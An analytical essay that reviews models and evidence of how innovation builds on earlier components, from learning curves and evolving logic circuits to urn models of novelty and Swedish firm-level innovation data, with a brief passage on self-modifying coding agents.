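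The same rule lets Fink and Reeves forecast a field's growth. From the 2,800 words that use only the letters a to q, they predicted 29,809 words for the whole alphabet. The word list has about 39,900 words, so the forecast was 25% too low. They describe it as within 2.8% of the true figure because they measure the error on a logarithmic scale.

Neither study includes researchers or time, since each stage is one more component. If a thousand times as much research effort collected components a thousand times as fast, the field would pass through the same stages in a thousandth of the time. The order of collection would then hardly matter, because any lead one strategy had over another would be very brief. Extra effort spent recombining components already collected would achieve nothing, since the model assumes, as Jones's does, that people immediately recognize every product they can make.

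### When changing one part disturbs others

Engineers go on improving a product for decades after they have every component and the first version works. Since T. P. Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production, researchers have often found that a product's cost falls by a constant percentage (20% is typical) each time cumulative production doubles. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) explains this pattern with a model in which the parts of a design depend on one another.

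The design has n components, and its total cost is the sum of theirs. A component can also be a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a forklift or a conveyor belt could do. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the other components that a change to it would affect. Together they form a cluster of d components.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
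4. Keep the changes if the cluster's total cost has fallen, and otherwise discard them all.

If d is 1, one new cost has to be low. If d is 3, a cheaper version of one part is no help when it makes the other two more expensive by a larger amount. In the simplest case, where new costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, halving a cluster's cost reduces the chance of a further improvement by a factor of about 2^d. Each halving therefore takes about 2^d times as many attempts as the one before. After t attempts, the total cost is proportional to

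t^(−1/(γd))

The constant γ measures how rare very low costs are for a single component, and is 1 in the simplest case. The number of components does not affect the exponent, so a design with a thousand parts improves at the same long-run rate as one with ten if each change affects the same number of parts in both, although the larger design takes longer to reach that rate.

If γd is 3, the exponent is one third. Doubling the number of attempts then cuts the cost by about 21%, close to the typical figure, and a thousandfold increase cuts it tenfold. If γd is 10, a thousandfold increase only halves the cost. Kortum's model gives the same return when 1/β is 0.1. The two models are closely related, because output per dollar has a Pareto tail with β equal to γd when costs can come arbitrarily close to zero. This gives a possible reason for the Pareto distribution that Jones found hard to justify.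 That condition is strong, though, since materials and energy put a floor under most costs.

The thousandfold increase is in the total number of attempts ever made, so a sudden rise in effort takes time to have its full effect. Suppose an industry has made attempts at a steady rate for 30 years, and the rate then rises a thousandfold. After one year, the total is 34 times what it was before the rise, and the cost has fallen by a factor of about 3.3. The tenfold reduction takes 30 years. At the old rate, the cost would have fallen by only 21% in those 30 years.

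In real designs, some components are much more interconnected than others, and these become bottlenecks. In one simulated design with seven components, the slowest to improve could do so only when its cost was redrawn together with those of three others, and the next slowest only together with one other. A thousandfold increase in attempts would eventually make the slowest component about 5.6 times cheaper and the next slowest about 32 times cheaper. The slowest component then accounts for most of the total cost, which falls in occasional large jumps instead of steadily.

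Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether technologies whose parts interact more improve more slowly. They took 27 technologies, whose performance improved by 3% to 65% a year, and counted six words or word stems in about 100 highly cited patents for each. The words, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", tend to appear where a patent describes one part causing trouble for another. Technologies whose patents used them less often improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The result supports the model, but the measure is crude, and inventors in slow-moving fields may write more about problems.

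Most attempts in McNerney and colleagues' model could run at the same time, because each draws new costs without reference to the existing design. Two attempts conflict only if both succeed and change the same component. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a good designer would start from the current design and use lessons from earlier attempts, which would make more of the work sequential.

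### A missing part or a chain of steps

If a product needs 40 components and people can acquire each one without having any of the others, they can acquire all 40 in parallel rather than one after another. The product becomes possible when they acquire the last missing component.

Independent components can be found faster than a chain of the same length only if researchers can run enough trials at once. If each trial has a 1% chance of producing the component it aims at, and researchers run one trial at a time, 40 independent components take as long on average as a chain of 40 links. With 1,000 trials per component in each round, a team would almost certainly have all 40 independent components after one round, while the chain would still take 40 rounds.

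When each component gets few trials per round, the last one can take much longer than a typical one. If 40 teams each run one trial per round on a different component, the average component arrives after 100 rounds, but the last arrives after about 426. Teams that finish early can cut the wait for the last component to a little over 100 rounds by helping with those still missing. With 100 trials per component in each round, the average component takes 1.6 rounds and the last takes about 4.8. Extra effort therefore helps most if researchers know which components are missing and can direct it at them.

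Products can also become components of other products, so something that needs many components can be built in stages that each need fewer. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, count at least 13 components in GPS, but only three if atomic clocks, satellites and receivers each count as one. Someone with a random half of all components would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having all 13, and a 1 in 8 chance of having all three.

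Fink and Teimouri tested this idea on words, recipes and combinations of drugs. They replaced a group of components with a single new one wherever it occurred, then compared how many products a random collection of the same size could make. Few replacements increased that number, because each new component takes up a place in the collection that another could have filled. Among recipes, only 9,839 of about 65 million groups of up to five ingredients increased the number of products. When they replaced the best pair 20 times in succession, the number of products rose 2- to 28-fold.

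Between 97% and 99% of the groups that helped were complete products, which Fink and Teimouri take as evidence that technologies are built from earlier ones. Part of this result follows from how they count, which gives complete products an advantage over other groups. In their example with the letters a, b, c and d, "ad" becomes a component, so anyone who draws it has already made the words "ad", "add" and "dad".

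Building GPS from subsystems lowers the threshold but adds rounds of development. Atomic clocks contain lasers, microwave cavities and vacuum chambers, so engineers need at least one round to build the clock and another to put it into the system. Different teams can work on the clocks, satellites and receivers during the same round.

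## Useful intermediate steps in simulated technologies and digital organisms

Engineers are more likely to build a product like GPS in stages if each stage is useful in itself, as the early radio devices were. Two computer experiments, one on logic circuits and one on self-copying programs, tested how much this matters by changing which intermediate steps earned a reward.

### From one gate to an adder

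The simulation by Arthur and Polak starts with a single component, the NAND gate. It has two inputs, and its output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Enough NAND gates can compute any logical function. Arthur and Polak also wrote a list of needs, which are useful functions that no circuit performs at the start. The full list has 87 needs, such as AND and OR with up to 15 inputs, or the addition of two numbers of up to eight bits (binary digits). For each need, a truth table gives the correct output for every possible input. The program then repeats four steps:

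1. Choose between 2 and 12 components at random from those that exist.
2. Wire them together at random, without loops, and work out the truth table of the result.
3. Keep the new circuit if it comes closer to a need than any existing circuit, or if it does the same job as an existing one with fewer parts.
4. Make it available as a component, and substitute it for any circuit it improves on, including inside larger circuits.

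The program may try several wirings in one simulation step, so the number of steps understates the number of trials.

The third rule gives credit for partial success. In one run, the program kept a circuit named TECH-712, which added two 2-bit numbers but got the lowest digit of the answer wrong. It later attached a few parts that corrected this digit, producing a working 2-bit adder.

After 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours of computing, the basic version had produced circuits as complex as a 4-bit adder, though no single run produced all of them. Arthur, in *The Nature of Technology*, describes long periods in which almost nothing happened, followed by bursts of invention. A full adder, which adds three single bits and is the repeating unit of larger adders, might appear after 32,000 steps, and adders for two, three and four bits would then follow fairly quickly. The order of invention varied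 between runs, as did the complex needs that remained unmet.

The results depended heavily on the list of needs.

| Needs on the list | Result |
|---|---|
| 13 needs chosen for building adders | An 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps |
| A broader list | In some runs, more than 675,000 steps before even a 4-bit adder |
| The 13 needs without the full adder | No 2-bit adder in a million steps |

The first two results overstate the benefit of a focused list of needs, because they compare a fast success with the slowest runs. In other runs with a broad list, a 4-bit adder appeared within 250,000 steps. A broad list also produces a wider range of useful circuits.

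In the third result, the program still gave credit for circuits that came close to a 2-bit adder, but this did not make up for leaving the full adder off the list of needs. Listing the full adder helped even before the program had built one. The program kept circuits that came close to a full adder, and these were also useful parts for a 2-bit adder, so it sometimes found the 2-bit adder first.

### Why blind search fails

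An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs, so its truth table has 2^16 = 65,536 rows. Each row lists nine output bits, so the table has 589,824 entries, each 0 or 1. There are therefore 2^589,824 possible functions, or more than 10^177,554, and only one of them is 8-bit addition. Arthur and Polak conclude that random combination had a negligible chance of finding it in 250,000 steps.

They are right, but the number overstates the difficulty, because most of these functions would need enormous circuits. Nine NAND gates are enough for a full adder, so 72 are enough for an 8-bit adder. There are fewer than 10²⁴⁰ ways to wire 72 gates to 16 inputs and choose nine outputs, though that is still far too many to search blindly.

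The program avoids this search by adding to circuits that already work. When it attaches one circuit to another, each input of the second has a 20% chance of remaining free and otherwise connects to a random output of the first. Once the program has selected a full adder and an existing adder, the chance of connecting them correctly is between 1 in 21 and 1 in 83, depending on the existing adder's size. The rules also allow it to attach seven full adders to a 1-bit adder in one step, but the chance of connecting them all correctly is about 1 in 9 trillion, so the program could save steps only by making vastly more trials, like the engineers who might try to skip links in a chain.

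This method works because addition is repetitive. When Arthur and Polak replaced the complex needs with random truth tables, the program often failed to reach them from the usual intermediate circuits. Replacing the intermediate needs with random tables of the same size also made the search less successful. A typical random function with 16 inputs and nine outputs would need tens of thousands of gates, and a circuit that computed one part of it correctly probably wouldn't help compute the rest. The method therefore requires a list of needs in order of difficulty in which the solutions to the easier needs are useful parts for the harder ones.

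### Programs that copy themselves

A year before Arthur and Polak's paper, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues published a similar experiment on evolution in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves and compete for computing time. A population has 3,600 programs, and each new copy overwrites another program, so programs that copy themselves faster tend to spread.

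The first program had 50 instructions. It needed 15 of them to copy itself efficiently, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors occurred about once in every four or five copies and could change, delete or insert an instruction. Each population evolved for about 16,000 generations, measured by the time the first program took to copy itself.

A program received extra computing time if it read in numbers and correctly performed one of nine logic functions on them. NAND was the only logical operation among the 26 available instructions, so programs had to build the other functions from it. The reward doubled with each NAND operation a function required.

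| Functions | Fewest NAND operations | Computing time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, "A or not B" | 2 | 4 |
| OR, "A and not B" | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU, the hardest, compares two 32-bit numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their bits match. The shortest EQU program that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand had 19 instructions. They then tested how often EQU evolved under different rewards.

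| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in every case, so no single function or pair was essential. The drop from 46% to 34% may be due to chance.

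The populations rewarded only for EQU never found it in about 1.1 billion programs, even though they tested more programs than the populations rewarded for all nine functions. They averaged 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. The populations rewarded for all nine functions found EQU about once for every 27 million programs tested. Allowing for chance, rewarding the simpler functions made EQU at least 13 times easier to find. The true factor could be much larger, but an experiment with no successes can only set a lower limit. For the same reason, Arthur and Polak's million steps without a 2-bit adder do not prove that a hundred million would also have failed.

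Removing one need stopped progress in Arthur and Polak's simulation, but removing two functions made little difference in Avida, probably because Avida offered more alternative routes. The programs that gave rise to the first EQU programs could perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, and each function was missing from at least one of these programs. In Arthur and Polak's short list of needs, no other need seems to have been a good substitute for the full adder.

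### Steps that look useless or harmful

Lenski and colleagues reconstructed the complete ancestry of the first program in one population to perform EQU. A sequence of 111 changes led from the original program to this one. Of these changes, 45 were beneficial, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful when they arose.

The change just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and more than halved its rate of reproduction. Only two programs ever had that exact set of instructions, but one of them produced a mutant that could perform EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful change in this mutant, it could no longer perform EQU. In five of the 23 successful populations, the last change before EQU was harmful, and in three of those, EQU depended on it.

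The first EQU program also reused much of what had evolved earlier. It had 60 instructions, and EQU needed 35 of them, 22 of which were also necessary for simpler functions. A single mutation completed the function, but only because nearly all the other necessary instructions were already in place.

Neutral changes can be important too. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) simulated the evolution of logical functions under a rule that discarded every mutation that did not immediately improve the result, including neutral ones. Under this rule, the majority function, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, evolved in 60% of runs with ten inputs and never with 20 or more. Some simpler functions still evolved reliably at those sizes.

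An intermediate step therefore has to survive long enough for something to build on it, but it doesn't have to be an improvement. In Avida, a harmful change could survive for a generation or so, which was sometimes long enough. In Arthur and Polak's program, a circuit that brought no immediate improvement was lost at once.

### Many trials, few steps

The number of trials in a search can grow while the number of useful steps stays the same. In *How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?*, Farheen, Boroda and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of NAND gates that initially computed NAND and had to evolve to compute AND. Each mutation rewired one connection. A network's score was the share of the four possible input pairs for which it gave the right output, so scores could be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

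According to the formula fitted to the results, a network of ten gates needed about 90 mutations on average, and one of 1,000 gates about 7,400. Most of the extra mutations rewired gates that had no effect on the output. But a network could improve at most four times, because each improvement raised the score by at least 25 percentage points.

In this example, larger networks increase the total work but not the longest chain. The mutations tried between improvements are independent, so a computer with enough processors could test them all at once and finish in about four rounds. The chain is short because the target is simple and the score has only five levels.

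The chains in Avida were much longer. The first EQU program in each successful population was between 51 and 721 changes away from the original program, although 16 would have been enough in principle. In the population Lenski and colleagues traced, the 111 changes took roughly 4,400 generations, or about 40 per change. Each useful change would have appeared sooner in a larger population, but a line of descent like this one would still need about a hundred generations in a population of any size, because only eight of the 111 changes involved more than one mutation.

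In both experiments, each intermediate must exist and survive before anything can build on it, so the steps have to happen in order. More research effort shortens the search for each intermediate, but it does not give anyone a reason to keep one that has no use.

### Larger groups of inventors

In *Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, Suyama and Sato (2020) adapted Arthur and Polak's program to test whether larger groups progress faster. In each trial, each group member built circuits independently. The group then pooled the useful ones for all members to use in the next trial. There were 16 needs, including adders for one to eight bits, and a run ended when the group had met them all or after 100,000 trials.

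| Group size | Runs that met every need | Median number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 20 | More than 100,000 |
| 2 | 2 of 20 | More than 100,000 |
| 4 | 11 of 19 | About 94,000 |
| 8 | 20 of 20 | About 51,000 |

(One run with a group of four stopped because of a memory error.)

Suyama and Sato conclude that each additional group member contributes less than the one before. The number of inventions rose less than in proportion to group size, especially early on, when every member had to wait for the same basic circuits. Larger groups caught up later. The evidence on improvements (more efficient versions of existing circuits) is harder to interpret, because Suyama and Sato describe their rate as proportional to group size in one place and to its square root in another.

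The completion times suggest that the losses were small. Doubling the group from four to eight cut the median time by 46%, while a perfect division of the work would have cut it by 50%. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.88 on research effort. The total work was also similar, at about 375,000 trials for groups of four and 408,000 for groups of eight. Lone inventors were limited to 100,000 trials, only about a quarter of that work, so it is not surprising that none finished.

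A group of eight is also far too small to show the limit set by a chain of steps. The group met a new need about once every 3,200 rounds on average, so it spent nearly all of its time on failed trials, which more members could have shared. If that average is a fair guide, the chain would become the main limit only with thousands of members. The simulated inventors also copied each other's circuits perfectly, which people do not always do.

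### Keeping inferior versions

Some computer scientists use open-ended search, which builds up a varied collection of results instead of aiming for a single final one. Any of these results may later be a stepping stone to something better. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) describes stepping stones as the dominant theoretical idea in this field and cites a 2011 paper by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley.

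Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to an AI agent that writes software and can modify its own code. Only the program around the underlying language model changed. The system archived every new version that could still edit code. It chose the next version to modify from the whole archive, favoring versions that performed well or had few descendants. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with two stricter ones on two sets of programming tasks.

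| Version chosen for modification | SWE-bench tasks solved | Polyglot tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Any version in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest that works | 23.0% | 14.0% |

A system that always modifies its latest version must build on any mistakes in that version, so its poor results do not show that keeping inferior versions helps. A comparison with a system that always modifies the best version so far is more informative, and there the archive added about 10 percentage points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, the final agent's ancestors included two versions that performed worse than their parents, much like the harmful changes in Avida. The system produced 80 new versions, two at a time, over about two weeks.

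A follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found even larger effects on other tasks. Without an archive, the median score fell from 0.71 to 0 for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and from 0.37 to 0.12 for designing the rewards used to train a simulated robot. The fall to 0 is less dramatic than it looks, because the original agent scored 0 only for answering in the wrong format. Scores without an archive also varied widely over five runs, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.56 for the first task.

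Other systems gained less from records of past attempts. In *SelfSearch* (2026), removing an agent's records of earlier attempts at self-improvement lowered its success rate by only 2.1 to 2.9 percentage points. These agents still inherited the improved code, so they could build on earlier steps without the records. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) gave a language model a simple archive of its past strategies for retraining itself. The archive made results more robust in the short term, but it could also make new strategies resemble each other sooner.

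### Who writes the list of needs

In both original experiments, the researchers chose which intermediate steps to reward. Arthur and Polak would have preferred the needs to come from simulated agents in an artificial world, but they used a fixed list to keep the model simple. Their list included the full adder, which engineers already knew to be the component that makes up larger adders, but nobody has such a list for technologies that do not exist yet.

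Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions that could lead to EQU. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, and that EQU never evolved without those rewards. This is a good answer to whether evolution can produce complex features. But neither experiment can show how often useful intermediates exist in nature or in an economy, because the experimenters supplied them.

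Korhonen and Kasmire (2012), in *Adder*, further criticize the circuit model because only a limited number of logical functions make sensible needs and because it is difficult to give the simulated inventors any foresight. They propose a simpler model, in which technologies are sums and needs are numbers. If the need is 10, a random draw of ones and signs might first produce 4. The program keeps this 4 as a component, and a later draw such as −4 − 1 − 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 meets the need. Researchers can add as many needs as they like. But the model makes progress easier, because a number closer to the target always counts as an improvement and is usually easy to reach. A missing intermediate need would probably matter much less than the missing full adder did.

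Real inventors have some foresight. A team that wants radar can work out that it needs a strong source of radio waves, and pay for its development even if nobody else wants one. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) automates this kind of planning. The system repeatedly divides a problem into smaller goals it can check, while also searching forward from the solutions it already has. It consistently outperformed the methods the paper compared it with.

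If Arthur and Polak's program could have worked backward like this, it might have found that a 2-bit adder needs a full adder, even without the full adder on the list, but it would still have had to build the full adder first. Planning this way also requires some knowledge of how the finished product will work. In 1850, nobody could have listed the parts of a radar set, because nobody knew that radio waves existed.

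## Why discoveries arrive steadily while possibilities multiply

A company that has made 20 kinds of product can pair them in 190 ways, and one that has made 40 can pair them in 780. If a company's rate of innovation were proportional to the number of combinations open to it, doubling the kinds of product it has made would roughly quadruple that rate. Total output would then explode, as it does in the TAP equation, and a single company would end up with nearly all of it.

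To see why one company would win, suppose two companies have 10 and 20 innovations, and each innovates in proportion to the square of its total. By the time the smaller one reaches 20, the larger one's total has become infinite. If each innovated in direct proportion to its total, the larger one would stay exactly twice as large. Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, proved a similar result for networks such as scientific citations. In their model, each new paper cites one earlier paper, chosen with probability proportional to k^γ, where k is the number of links the earlier paper already has. If γ is above 1, nearly all new papers end up citing the same one. If γ is exactly 1, some papers collect far more citations than others, but none receives nearly all of them. The same mathematics applies to companies if k counts their innovations.

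Neither the explosion nor the single winner has appeared. US patents have grown only exponentially since about 1900. In *Rise and fall of the giants?*, Hylmö and Taalbi (2024) used records going back to 1890 and found that large engineering firms such as Ericsson, SKF and ASEA produced slightly less than half of all Swedish innovations at their peak in the 1960s, and less than 10% by the 2010s.

The absence of a dominant company is the weaker of the two pieces of evidence, because a single company would dominate only if each company combined just its own products. If companies could freely build on each other's products, output could grow explosively without any company pulling ahead.

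### Drawing from an urn

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, built a model in which the possibilities keep growing while discoveries become rarer. It adapts an urn model by the mathematician George Pólya. An urn holds balls of different colors, and each color stands for a word, a song, an invention or anything else a person might try. The model repeats three steps:

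1. Draw a ball at random and write down its color.
2. Return the ball together with ρ extra balls of the same color.
3. If the color has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a brand-new color.

The extra copies represent habit, since people tend to reuse what they have used before. The new colors represent the part of the adjacent possible that a discovery opens up. Each discovery adds ν + 1 new colors but removes one color from the undiscovered set, so the number of undiscovered colors increases by ν.

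Suppose ρ is 2, ν is 1 and the urn starts with four balls of different colors. The first ball drawn, say a red one, is certain to be new. The urn then holds eight balls, three red and five in colors not yet drawn, so the chance that the next draw is a discovery is 5/8. After that draw, whether or not it was a discovery, the chance falls to 1/2. The number of undrawn colors never falls, but copies of drawn colors accumulate faster.

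After a large number of draws t, with D colors discovered, the urn contains about νD undrawn colors and about ρt copies (if ν is smaller than ρ). The chance of a discovery is therefore about (ν/ρ) × D/t, which means that 1% more draws produce ν/ρ percent more colors. It follows that

D is proportional to t^(ν/ρ)

This is Heaps' law, which linguists use to describe how the vocabulary of a text grows with its length. With a ratio of 1/2, as in the example, doubling the number of discoveries takes four times as many draws. If ν is larger than ρ, a constant share of draws are discoveries. Tria and colleagues measured the exponent in several records of human activity.

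| Record | Exponent | Increase in different items when the record is ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Words in books | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
| Artists played on Last.fm, a music site | 0.56 | 3.6 times |
| Songs played on Last.fm | 0.68 | 4.8 times |
| Wikipedia pages edited | 0.77 | 5.9 times |
| Tags on the bookmarking site del.icio.us | 0.78 | 6.0 times |

This result requires the third step. In an older urn model by Hoppe, new colors appear but don't lead to others. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) notes that the number of colors then grows only logarithmically. Each tenfold increase in draws would add the same number of colors as the last.

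Some discoveries in the urn must also wait for others, because nobody can draw a color before the discovery that adds it. With ν at 1, each discovery adds two new colors, so even with unlimited simultaneous draws, the number of new discoveries can at most double each round. Starting from one color, a million discoveries take at least 20 rounds. With ρ at 2 and only one draw at a time, a million discoveries would take on the order of a trillion draws, nearly all of them repeats. Extra research effort could therefore speed up this search enormously.

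### Lineages that never combine

Taalbi (2022), in *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible*, quotes a 2019 objection from Stuart Kauffman, who called the model "lovely" but pointed out that "there is no cross-talk between lineages". A red ball may lead to an orange one and the orange one to a blue one, but red and blue never combine to make something new. Each color therefore has only one parent, unlike most technologies. Tria and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that recombination takes place in a "black box".

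*The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (Di Bona, Bellina and colleagues, 2023) partly answers the objection by counting new pairs, such as two familiar words that appear next to each other for the first time. In the urn model, new pairs eventually grow at almost the same rate as new colors. Real records vary much more. For example, Last.fm users who discovered songs equally fast could differ widely in how often they played new pairs of songs. Di Bona and colleagues therefore replaced the urn with a walk through a network, in which using a link for the first time creates further links between known items. With one choice of settings, a walk ten times as long visits 3.6 times as many items and 7.4 times as many pairs. The network model fits the records better, but a new pair never becomes an item that can enter further pairs, in the way that an amplifier becomes part of an oscillator.

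*Interacting Innovation processes* (2023) links several urns, so that a discovery in one adds new colors, which represent new possibilities, to all of them. Ideas can then spread between fields, but each new color still comes from a single discovery.

### Taalbi's urn with recombination

Taalbi puts combination into the urn itself. An organization has launched k innovations, which include new types of product and improvements to existing types. It has D types in total, but searches only D* of them at a time for combinations of λ types. Let R be the number of such combinations. A fraction ν of them lead to new types. A fraction ρ lead to improvements, and each type offers more of these the more versions of it exist, on average k/D. The rate of innovation is then

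(ν + ρk/D) × R

The share of innovations that are new types rather than improvements is νD/(νD + ρk). R cancels out, so the number of combinations an organization searches affects how fast it innovates but not this share. The equation is almost the same as the one for the original urn and gives the same Heaps' law.

In the strong case, organizations search everything they have, so D* equals D and R grows roughly as D^λ. By Heaps' law, D grows as k^(ν/ρ), which makes the rate of innovation proportional to

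k^(1 + (ν/ρ)(λ − 1))

The exponent is above 1 even for pairs, so this case leads to both the explosion and the single winner.

In the weak case, organizations search only a limited window of types, because absorbing unfamiliar knowledge takes a lot of resources. If a company searches 20 types one year, then keeps 18 and adds 3 others the next, its window grows by 5% to 21. Taalbi assumes that the share of types a company keeps and the share it adds both settle at long-run averages. The window then grows by a steady percentage, which he uses to derive that the rate of innovation is proportional to k.

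This derivation comes close to assuming its conclusion, because innovation grows by a steady percentage only if the window does. If the window stayed at 20 types, the rate would rise more slowly than k, and percentage growth would gradually decline. The weak case shows that limited search can prevent an explosion, but it does not explain why companies would widen their search at the pace steady growth requires.

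### Swedish innovations, 1908 to 2016

Taalbi predicted that companies would start in the strong case and end in the weak one. He tested this on 3,086 innovations launched by 1,493 Swedish organizations between 1908 and 2016. The innovations were drawn from edited articles in two engineering trade journals, excluding advertisements and press releases. Counting launched innovations avoids a weakness of patent data, since many patents never become products.

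He found that a company's rate of innovation was proportional to k^0.997 (standard error about 0.02), where k is the number of its past innovations. A company with 10% more past innovations therefore launched about 10% more new ones per year. For companies with few innovations, the exponent was about 1.5. The strong case for pairs predicts an exponent of about 1.6 if ν/ρ is 0.587, the value he estimated from the number of product types. At that ratio, a company with 10 innovations has about four product types and one with 100 has about 15.

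His baseline estimates imply the following rates. The last column shows what would happen if the strong case for pairs held at every size.

| Past innovations | New innovations per year | If companies searched all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 29 |

Proportionality means that a company's total grows by a steady percentage. At these rates, it grows by about 1.9% a year whatever its size, and doubles about every 36 years. If a company with 10 innovations instead added a fixed 0.19 a year, it would need about 52 years to reach 20 and another 104 to reach 40.

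The two journals reported only 53% of the innovations that a larger set of 15 journals recorded after 1970, although the larger set gave a similar exponent of 0.97. The data also omit many process improvements that companies kept in-house and some products that engineering firms launched in other industries. Taalbi counted merged companies as one from the beginning, so Volvo's total includes innovations by firms that it later absorbed.

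The exponent is also less certain than its small standard error suggests. It fell to 0.65, clearly below 1, when he averaged the data over all companies with the same number of past innovations. It returned to about 1 when he accounted for how broadly companies searched, but with a standard error of 0.2.

A more basic problem is that proportionality can appear even if no company ever speeds up. Suppose some companies always launch one innovation a year and others one every 50 years. After 20 years, a company with 20 past innovations is almost certainly one of the fast ones, so it will probably launch more next year than a company with one. With the right mix of fast and slow companies, the number of new innovations is almost exactly proportional to the number of past ones. Some of Taalbi's regressions adjust for a company's age or for the calendar year, but none adjusts for lasting differences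 between companies. Following individual companies for decades would show whether they speed up, but the average organization in the data has only two innovations.

The distribution of innovations among companies is also only weak evidence that growth within each company is exactly proportional. It roughly follows the power law that proportional growth predicts, but a lognormal distribution fits at least as well, and better in 1970. Krapivsky and colleagues warn that exponents between 0.8 and 1 give nearly the same distribution for sites with up to 1,000 links, and the largest Swedish total is only about 160. The data are still good evidence against a single winner.

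### More people at the same speed

Taalbi's model describes single organizations, but total output also depends on how many people are searching. In *The gold-rush effect*, Bellina, Di Bona and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million European patents and 7 million papers in mathematics, physics and astronomy from 1980 to 2020. Total output grew roughly exponentially while output per active inventor or author stayed almost constant, so nearly all the growth came from an increase in the number of active inventors and authors.

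They explain this with an urn that many explorers share, in which discoveries attract newcomers. In the data, about 1.33 new inventors appeared for each new combination of technology codes, and 0.89 new authors for each new combination of keywords. If each discovery attracts a fixed number of people, output grows exponentially, even though each person works at a constant speed. If the number attracted is proportional to the number already there, output reaches a singularity. If each discovery attracts fewer people than the one before, growth stays about as slow as in the single urn.

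The measure of output per person leaves out anyone who published nothing that year, so it would miss a decline if inventors began to have more years without a patent. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Discoveries may have attracted people to research, or governments and companies may have hired more researchers for other reasons, and those researchers then made more discoveries. The urn model would fit the totals about equally well in both cases.

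### Telling the explanations apart

There are at least four explanations for why growth stays steady while possibilities multiply. Each implies something different that researchers could look for.

| Explanation | What researchers should observe |
|---|---|
| Testing is scarce (Weitzman) | More money for tests produces proportionally more discoveries, even if nobody learns about new fields |
| Better ideas are ever harder to find (Jones, Kortum) | Discoveries may multiply, but beating the best existing method takes more and more trials |
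| Search windows are limited (Taalbi) | Companies with equal budgets launch more if they know more fields |
| Old components lose their usefulness | Inventors draw mainly on recent components, however many old ones exist |

Taalbi's data cannot be used to test whether better ideas are harder to find, because a minor product counts as much as a major one. They offer some support for the limited-windows explanation. Companies that searched more broadly launched somewhat more products, and what a company had made before helped predict what it would make next, though less reliably when it entered a new field. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, shipbuilders and paper manufacturers had fewer routes into other industries than steel or radio manufacturers. But companies might also stay close to what they know if their only constraint were how much they could test, because they would test the most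 promising combinations first.

The US evidence on limited windows is indirect. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* models inventors who move further apart as the range of ideas grows, which makes it harder for them to learn from each other. It attributes roughly 40% of the long-run decline in US research productivity to this effect, though the figure depends on the model's calibration.

In *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) model ageing by assuming that a component becomes less useful as more inventions follow it. If each invention combines two components, the number of inventions grows by a steady percentage only when a component's usefulness is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of later inventions. If usefulness falls exponentially, the number of new inventions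 per year eventually becomes constant. This constant rate would contradict Taalbi's result if it applied within companies.

Ageing could also explain why no company dominates. *Time-invariant degree growth in preferential attachment network models* (2020) proves that a network whose members become less attractive with age cannot have a single winner. Since both ageing and limited windows fit the lack of a winner, other evidence is needed to distinguish them. The age of the components in new inventions could distinguish them, because a company with a limited window may keep using old components that it knows well.

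### If search capacity jumps

If research effort suddenly rises a thousandfold, discoveries in Weitzman's model become about a thousand times as frequent once combinations are plentiful, while in Kortum's model the productivity of the best idea only doubles.

When a company searches only a limited window of product types, the effect of extra effort depends on whether it also widens that window. A company that searches 20 types has 190 pairs to test. If it has been testing 10 a year, a thousandfold increase lets it test all of them in about a week, after which it must wait for new types. Searching 200 types would give it 19,900 pairs, about a hundred times as many. A company that could search everything it had ever made would return to the strong case, in which innovation accelerates. Taalbi also thinks the whole economy could grow faster than exponentially if many more inventors took up combinations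 that existing companies ignore, but he expects such periods to be temporary.

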